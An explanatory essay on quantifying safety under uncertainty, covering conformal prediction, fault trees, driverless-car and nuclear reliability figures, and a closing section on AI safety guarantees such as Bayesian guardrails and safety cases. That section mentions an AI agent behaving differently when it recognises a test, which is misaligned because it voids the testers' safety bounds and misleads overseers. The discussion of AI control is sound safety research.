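An outcome with a large error has few recorded scores above it, so its p-value is small. The prediction set for an error rate α contains every outcome whose p-value exceeds α.

Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, describe how to convert these p-values into probabilities. They first raise the largest p-value to one, then set the upper probability of any event to the largest p-value among its outcomes. The credal set contains every probability distribution that satisfies these upper limits. If the largest p-value were left below one, no distribution could satisfy them. The table uses invented p-values for a pedestrian at the kerb.

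| Event | p-value | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.80, raised to 1 | 85% | 100% |
| Crosses | 0.15 | 0% | 15% |
| Turns back | 0.04 | 0% | 4% |
| Crosses or turns back | | 0% | 15% |

At an error rate of 10%, the conformal prediction set contains waiting and crossing. The credal set gives the same answer, because "waits or crosses" is the smallest set of outcomes with a lower probability of at least 90%. Its lower probability is 96%, while "waits" alone has only 85%. Caprio and colleagues proved that the two methods always agree for full conformal prediction, which recomputes the scores for every candidate outcome instead of setting data aside. Chau and colleagues extended the result to split conformal prediction when there are finitely many outcomes.

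These probabilities have a frequentist guarantee. A false claim about what the pedestrian will do gets a lower probability of 90% or more only if the true outcome has a p-value of 10% or less, and that happens in at most 10% of cases. The credal set therefore satisfies the Martin–Liu criterion, applied to a future outcome instead of a fixed quantity.

But the credal set need not contain the true probabilities for this pedestrian. The guarantee is an average over all situations, so at night the true probability of crossing might be 40% while the upper probability is 15%. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger guarantee: the set contains the true distribution with a stated frequency. However, the method requires calibration data with a distribution of outcomes for each case, which traffic records cannot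 provide.

If a company had credal sets that always contained the true distribution, it could guarantee coverage in every situation. Javanmardi and colleagues give the example of three labels with probabilities of 60–70%, 30–40% and 0–10%. The first two labels together must have at least 90% coverage in that particular case, because the third has a probability of at most 10%. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the guarantee depends on assuming that the credal set is correct, not on data alone.

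The conversion also has a limit in predicting positions. Chau and colleagues prove that for common versions of split conformal prediction with continuous quantities, any uncertainty measure calculated from the credal set of ranks is the same for every input. Such a measure would give the same value for a person at a bus stop and a running child, even if the child's predicted region was much larger. By contrast, in experiments with a fixed list of labels, measures based on the credal set often found useful differences between cases whose prediction sets had the same size.

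### Updating and combining

Caprio (2025), in *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction*, argues that conformal prediction connects frequentist, Bayesian and imprecise probability. Under certain mathematical conditions, conformal prediction is the same procedure as constructing a credal set from the data and then deriving a prediction region from that set. If the scores come from a Bayesian forecast, the conformal region approaches the Bayesian prediction region as the amount of data grows.

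In *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) argue that conformal prediction is not equivalent to Bayesian inference. They accept its coverage guarantee but deny that this guarantee supplies probabilities that someone can revise, combine or apply under new conditions.

Their most practical argument is that the size of the disc depends on the mix of situations in the calibration data. Suppose pedestrians behave identically in two cities, but one city has more of them at night. A company that calibrates in each city will get a larger disc in that city, even for a pedestrian at noon, although the number of people who go out after dark should not affect the probability of what that pedestrian will do.

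Datta and colleagues give a second argument, about sequences of predictions. They show that if someone treats conformal statements as probabilities and updates them case by case, an opponent can find an infinite collection of bets that each look favourable to that person but together guarantee them a loss. The engineering version of this problem is harder to dismiss than the betting version, which may not trouble a frequentist who never offered to bet.

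Suppose the car in the example detects that the pedestrian has started to move, which rules out waiting. It now needs the probability that the pedestrian is crossing rather than turning back. The credal set contains distributions in which crossing has zero probability and turning back has 4%, and others in which the reverse is nearly true. The updated probability of crossing can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, which gives the car no information about which way the pedestrian is going.

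Combining prediction sets is nearly as wasteful, because their error rates may add up. If a camera and a radar each produce a region with 90% coverage, the overlap contains the pedestrian at least 80% of the time. Without further assumptions, this is the strongest guarantee available, even though agreement between two sensors ought to increase confidence in the pedestrian's location.

Datta and colleagues recommend keeping a full probability model for planning and updating, and using conformal sets only as a final check. A car would use the model's probabilities to compare braking with swerving, then reject any path that entered a conformal region. The coverage guarantee would apply to those regions but not to the model's probabilities, which engineers would have to test separately by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

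## How the numbers support a safety argument

Engineers can calculate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour even when they cannot observe it. They break the failure down into smaller failures that are common enough to count, estimate how often each happens, and combine the estimates. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes this mixture of testing and multiplication as the logical core of formal reliability assessments for both aircraft and nuclear reactors.

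### Fault trees and common causes

A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would cause an accident. If any one of several failures would cause it, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small. If the accident requires all of the failures, and they are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose a driverless car has two braking channels and can stop with either one. Each channel fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ in any hour, which engineers can confirm with 300,000 failure-free hours of testing. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Confirming that figure by testing the complete system would take 30 billion failure-free hours.

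The result is very different if one cause, such as a flooded connector or a fault in shared software, can disable both channels. If p is the failure probability of each channel and a share β of its failures also strikes the other, the probability that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Share of failures that strike both channels | Both fail, if each channel fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour | Both fail, if each channel fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour |
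|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.01% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

If only 1% of failures affect both channels, the system is a thousand times more likely to fail than it would be if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel exposed to the same causes of failure would hardly help.

To keep the total at 10⁻⁹ per hour, no more than about one channel failure in 11,000 can affect both channels. To show this by counting, the engineers would have to observe about 33,000 failures of one channel, none of which affected the other. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, that would still take about 3.3 billion hours, unless they can argue from the design that the channels fail independently.

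The figure of 10⁻¹⁰ also assumes that both channels are working at the start of every hour. If a mechanic checks the brakes every 1,000 hours and a failed channel goes unnoticed until the next check, each channel has about a 1% chance of failing between checks. The probability that both fail between checks is then about 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, even if their failures are independent.

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) illustrates the danger of assuming that failures are independent with the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing twelve in the same year would be about 10⁻¹¹. In 2011, a single tsunami disabled twelve of them.

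### A worked example from BMW

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour, with a human driver available to take over. Its examples use numbers chosen for clarity rather than realism.

The safety argument starts from a benchmark for human drivers. In the example, a billion hours of comparable driving result in 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The automated system's rate has to be lower than this by a chosen safety factor. The comparison leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so it is narrower than the driverless company's claim about all fatal crashes.

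The engineers then divide the permitted risk among hazardous scenarios. For a brief event such as a car cutting in, the injury rate is

(rate of the scenario) × (probability of a wrong reaction) × (probability of a collision) × (probability of injury).

Some scenarios are so rare that the car needs no protection against them. Suppose one tree has fallen onto a German motorway in ten years. The engineers cautiously assume one every five years and estimate that a tree will fall just in front of the car 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car never reacts and a tenth of the collisions cause severe injuries, the rate of such collisions is only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which the engineers accept.

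A stopped vehicle that juts into the lane is much more common, occurring about once every 50 hours. If the car never reacted, and a tenth of the collisions were fatal, there would be 2 × 10⁻³ fatal crashes per hour. The engineers allow 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes per hour from this scenario, so the car may fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. Estimating such a low probability directly would take about two million encounters without a failure.

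They therefore give the car three sensor channels, which use a camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner). The car brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. In 1,000 staged encounters, the channels miss it zero, one and two times. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), which is the average belief of an analyst who started with a uniform prior. The three estimates are about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two channels miss the obstacle is

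p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

This failure probability is still 22 times the permitted limit. By the same formula, the system would meet the limit if each channel passed about 2,450 encounters without a miss. But if 1% of the misses had a cause that affected all three channels, the failure probability would be at least 4 × 10⁻⁶, eight times the limit.

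Werling and colleagues expect such common causes. Radar and lidar both have difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background. Rain makes the sensors detect obstacles later and lengthens the braking distance, so an analyst who treats the two effects as independent will underestimate the risk. The engineers train the channels on separate data and run track experiments to find out which conditions affect which sensors. They then connect these conditions in a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each quantity depends on the values of others. They concede that the dependence between outright sensor failures is hard to estimate because such failures are so rare.

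In their example, a simulation of 100,000 encounters gives a rate of 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour. The rate for this one scenario is more than seven times the human benchmark for all scenarios together. The simulation shows that the car's speed contributes most to the risk, so the engineers limit how much faster it may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

The estimate has a 95% interval of about ±19% but, like any simulated rate, it is a frequency within the model. The model also leaves out software bugs. Werling and colleagues say there is no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability, so they rely on standards for writing and checking code.

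### Adding up worst cases

An analyst who is unsure about every part of a system may use the upper bound for each one. Suppose a system fails if any of its hundred parts fails, and each part has passed 3,000 tests without a failure. The 95% upper bound for each part is one failure in 1,000 demands, so adding the bounds gives one in ten for the system.

This is far too pessimistic. If the hundred failure probabilities added up to one in ten, the chance of passing all 300,000 tests would be about e⁻³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on their sum is one in 1,000, the same as for a single part, because with any larger sum the chance of passing them all would be less than 5%.

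The effect is smaller for BMW's three sensors. Putting each channel's 95% upper bound into the formula gives a failure probability of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Combining the three uncertainties properly, with the same uniform priors, gives a 95% limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

Werling and colleagues recommend keeping the cautious assumptions that hardly affect the total and replacing the influential ones with data. For example, treating a late detection as no detection exaggerates the risk, because a car that brakes late may still avoid a collision or hit the obstacle more slowly. They add that conservative assumptions don't always lead to conservative results. A car that brakes at the slightest sign of an obstacle is safer in the blocked lane, but it will make more needless emergency stops during the rest of the journey.

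### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators judge software by how its developers worked. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the severity of a possible failure determines how rigorously the developers must specify, review and test the program. How the quality of that work relates to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is a matter of judgement. This approach is hard to apply to machine learning because, as Delseny and colleagues point out, data determine most of the behaviour of learned software, rather than written instructions as in conventional programs.

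The rules for driverless vehicles also rely mainly on documented safety arguments. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to demonstrate that a fully automated vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk, for occupants and other road users, than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition compares two frequencies but does not specify how confident the manufacturer has to be.

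The regulation's technical annex suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, and it allows manufacturers to justify other measures. At 30 miles an hour, this is 0.33 deaths per hundred million miles, less than a third of the current US rate. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the criterion, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death, which is not possible through test driving before approval.

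The EU also limits how many people are exposed to a mistaken approval. Its small-series scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres an hour. The new rules require the parking system to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. They set no probability for this and let the approval authority choose the pass and fail criteria for the tests.

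In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It requires a safety case and a company-wide system for managing safety, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, gives its number as 185 and lists cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles it covers. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass and fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on a companion UN rule, likewise notes that there is no single performance threshold.

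The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This benchmark is stricter than average traffic but harder to express as a frequency, because crash statistics are not broken down by driver competence. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but set no maximum crash rate.

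These rules make the safety argument more important than any single number. A regulator can reject an argument because one step is weak, even if the final figure meets the target. The disadvantage is that two authorities may accept very different risks without either noticing.

### From an upper bound to a decision

Suppose the driverless company reports a 95% upper bound of one fatal crash per hundred million miles and asks to expand its service. An argument from this bound to permission needs at least six premises:

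1. The record contains every fatal crash and the correct mileage.
2. Crashes occurred independently and at a constant rate, and the company decided in advance when to stop counting.
3. This is not one of the occasions on which the procedure gives a false bound.
4. The cars will run the same software on the same mix of roads as in the record.
5. The fleet poses no serious danger that such a record would probably miss.
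6. One fatal crash per hundred million miles is an acceptable risk for the people exposed to it.

The confidence level concerns only the third premise. An auditor can check the first, and the others depend on engineering evidence or value judgements. A regulator with a 2% doubt about each of those other five premises may be only 90% sure that all five are true.

The fifth premise is easy to overlook. Suppose a fleet drives a hundred million miles a year, and ordinary crashes kill an average of one person per hundred million miles. Suppose also that about once a century, a faulty update or a cyberattack would kill a hundred people at once. These rare events would also average one death a year, so they would make up half the fleet's risk. Yet the fleet has a 90% chance of driving for ten years, or a billion miles, without such an event, and its record would then contain no sign of this danger.

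The sixth premise is partly ethical. If human drivers cause 0.8 deaths among vehicle occupants and 0.2 among pedestrians per hundred million miles, a fleet that causes 0.3 and 0.5 respectively causes fewer deaths overall. But pedestrians, who did not choose to ride in the cars, face two and a half times the previous risk. A regulator could reasonably reject this trade even if it knew the total exactly.

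The decision is harder when the target lies inside the interval. Three fatal crashes in 300 million miles give an observed rate of one per hundred million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 2.9. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. The regulator should refuse permission if new fleets have to prove that they are safe, but an existing fleet may stay on the road if the regulator can withdraw it only by proving that it is dangerous.

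A regulator can also estimate the risk of a limited trial. Over a further 50 million miles, a fleet at the target would have 0.5 fatal crashes on average, and fleets at the lower and upper ends of the interval would have 0.1 and 1.5. If the true rate is within the interval, the trial would therefore cause at most about one more fatal crash, on average, than a fleet at the target would. The regulator would also have to judge whether the knowledge gained is worth that risk, which can't be determined from the interval.

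### The record of nuclear figures

Nuclear engineers have used fault trees long enough that we can compare the accident rates they calculated with the rates observed. Raju did this for core damage, in which fuel inside the reactor melts. The manufacturers calculated rates of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for the French EPR, 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ for the American AP1000 and 10⁻⁷ for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors worldwide had operated for 15,247 reactor-years and had, by Raju's count, eight core-damage accidents, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years.

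Raju assumed a constant accident rate and a uniform prior, and found a probability of 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate was as low as the EPR figure. A frequentist would reject the figure just as firmly after calculating that, at the EPR's rate, the chance of eight or more accidents would be only 5 × 10⁻²¹. Raju argues, however, that only Bayesian methods can be used to determine how confidently to reject the figure.

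Three of the eight accidents happened at Fukushima and had the same cause, so they were not independent. Counting them as one raises Raju's probability to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which makes no practical difference.

A much more important difference is that the calculated figures are for new designs, while the accidents happened in older reactors. Raju tried to account for this with a model in which the accident rate falls as the industry gains experience, and still found a probability of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. But the model assumes that safety has improved at most fiftyfold since the first commercial reactors. The EPR figure is more than 700 times lower than the average rate in the record, so this assumption largely rules out the manufacturer's claim before the data are considered.

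An average can also hide large differences between reactors. If 5% of reactors had a core-damage rate of one in 100 per year and the rest had a rate of 10⁻⁷ per year, the average would be about the same as the one observed. The record shows that the industry as a whole did not have a rate of 10⁻⁷, but some individual reactors could still have had a rate that low.

The 1975 Rasmussen report, the first systematic study of this kind, allows a fairer comparison because it described reactors of its own time. It estimated one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least eight accidents by the end of 2012 would be about one in 700,000, and the chance of at least six would be about one in 7,000. The actual rate was about ten times the estimate. The comparison is still imperfect because the report covered American designs and the accidents include Chernobyl.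 The observed rate lies within the wide range of core-melt probabilities that Lederman collected in 1985, so some analysts of older plants produced realistic figures.

Raju also uses the suppliers' behaviour as evidence. Indian law limited compensation for an accident to about 25 billion rupees. If the Kudankulam figure of 10⁻⁷ were right, insuring a reactor for the full amount should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, yet foreign suppliers refused to accept even partial liability. Raju concludes that they did not believe the calculated figures. Their refusal is some evidence for this, but they may also have feared that a government would ignore the limit after a disaster, since some estimates put the damage from Fukushima at 200 billion dollars.

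Officials have also made the opposite mistake of reading too much into clean records. In 2011 India's prime minister called the country's 335 reactor-years of safe operation impeccable. A country whose reactors had the worldwide accident rate would have had an 84% chance of the same record.

### Why aviation did better

The figures for airliners have been much more accurate, even though aviation engineers also test parts and multiply the results. Downer argues that this accuracy comes from service records rather than from the multiplication. New airliners differ so little from earlier ones that regulators can, in effect, predict a new type's reliability from its predecessors' records.

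Downer attributes this to three practices that depend on one another. Airlines accumulate enormous operating experience, investigators examine accidents in great detail, and manufacturers avoid large changes that would make those lessons irrelevant. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, engineers learned that stress fractures formed at the corners of square windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. Manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

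Concorde, a radical departure from earlier designs, made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash. According to Downer, this made it ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. But one crash is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an aircraft with a true rate of one fatal crash per million flights would still have had a 5% chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights.

A better-documented failure of prediction involves the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, which were of a kind new to large airliners. Raju reports that Boeing expected a battery to vent smoke once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of this would have been about one in 74,000. The case fits Downer's explanation, because engineers had no long service record for these batteries.

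Aviation's accident record tests the total for all failure conditions, and that total could be right even if many of the individual figures of 10⁻⁹ were wrong. An aircraft type's whole service life is too short to test any one of these figures, so aviation's good record does not confirm each of them.

Nuclear power lacks all three of aviation's advantages. There were only about 400 commercial reactors in 2011, of many different designs. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts argued that the accidents had little relevance to other plants. Downer replies that if accidents elsewhere are irrelevant to a reactor's safety, so are the years that other reactors have run without an accident.

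A driverless fleet gains experience quickly, and its engineers can apply the lesson of one crash to every car. But its software changes often, so its history is less informative than that of an airliner, whose design is more stable. If Downer is right, a company that changed its software less often would have a more predictable failure rate, but it would take longer to correct known faults.

### AI systems without an operating record

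General-purpose AI systems do not have aviation's long history, and their tests support only modest claims. If an AI agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a harmful act, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful acts is one per 1,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, the agent could commit a thousand harmful acts daily and still be within the bound. The bound applies to actual use only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the agent does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

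#### Proofs about a model of the world

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system will meet the specification. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm, such as 10⁻⁶ per action.

That probability is a frequency within the model. If a model of a chemical plant leaves out the possibility that a valve will stick, the plant can explode even if the proof is flawless. To apply the result to the actual plant, someone has to judge how likely the model is to be adequate. By the earlier calculation, a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong raises the bound from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

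The verifier still has an advantage over testing because it can cover every situation the model allows, including some that might never occur in a billion tests. Engineers can then concentrate on whether the model matches the world, although this may be the hardest part of the problem for a system that acts on people and institutions.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's plan called for world models that contain both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. An analyst uses Bayesian probabilities when there is enough evidence to weigh the possibilities, and a set of models when there is not.

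Suppose engineers want to know how likely an AI controller is to cause a grid blackout in the next hour. They have two models of demand and no basis for weighing one against the other. Under the first model, the probability is either 10⁻⁶ or 3 × 10⁻⁶, depending on an equipment failure rate, and the engineers consider both values equally likely, so the average is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Under the second model, the average is 10⁻⁵. The guarantee has to use the larger average, 10⁻⁵.

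This figure combines blackout probabilities, which are frequencies within the models, with equal weights, which are degrees of belief. Choosing the larger result is a decision rule and has no probability attached. The guarantee holds for the real grid only if one of the two models is accurate enough and the beliefs about the equipment are reasonable.

#### A bound from cautious theories

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues took a related approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They imagine an AI system that assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works and updates them as data arrive. Before another AI system acts, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm under theories that are cautious and plausible, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

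A simplified version of their result for data that need not be independent shows how this works:

1. Suppose the true theory is on the list and has a prior probability of w.
2. If the data really come from that theory, the average value of one divided by its updated probability never rises above its starting value, 1/w.
3. It follows that the chance of the true theory's probability ever falling below δw is at most δ.
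4. The guardrail considers every theory with a probability of at least δw and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them gives.
5. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those considered, so the true probability of harm is never above the guardrail's figure.

Suppose w is 1% and δ is 5%, so the guardrail considers every theory with a probability of at least 0.05%. Three theories remain, with probabilities of 97%, 2.9% and 0.1%. Under them, the probability of harm from an action is 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 30%, respectively. The weighted average is only about three in 10,000, but the guardrail uses 30% and blocks the action.

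The 5% is a frequentist error rate, the share of possible histories in which the guardrail would ever drop the true theory from consideration. It works like the coverage of a confidence procedure. The 30% is a probability within one theory. The 1% is a degree of belief, and the guarantee depends on it because the guardrail needs a lower bound on the true theory's prior probability. If the true theory is not on the list, the guarantee does not hold.

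The guardrail may also be too cautious to be useful. A long list of theories gives each one a small prior probability, so the threshold is low and many alarming theories stay above it until the system has collected a lot of data. A shorter list makes the guardrail less restrictive but is more likely to omit the true theory.

#### Confidence in a safety case

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write safety cases like those engineers use for aircraft and power plants. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, examines how much confidence such a case can justify. Its example is an argument that a model is not capable enough to help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The paper breaks this claim into smaller ones and tries to give each a probability.

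These probabilities are degrees of belief. A claim such as "the tests would have revealed the dangerous ability" concerns one model and one set of tests, so it has no obvious frequency. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to assign numbers, but thought that trying could improve a safety case by exposing its weak steps. They also tried replacing a panel of human experts with language models, which makes the process easier to repeat. Each model produces estimates, then revises them based on the other models' stated reasons.

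Agreement on such a panel is weak evidence if its members are copies of the same model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. If five independent experts each have a 10% chance of overlooking a flaw, the chance that all five overlook it is one in 100,000. If the five are instead copies that always make the same errors, the chance is still 10%.

Counting past errors, as Bishop and colleagues proposed for other safety claims, would be the natural way to test these beliefs. But the count would miss any false claim that nobody had yet discovered, because an undiscovered ability looks the same as an absent one.
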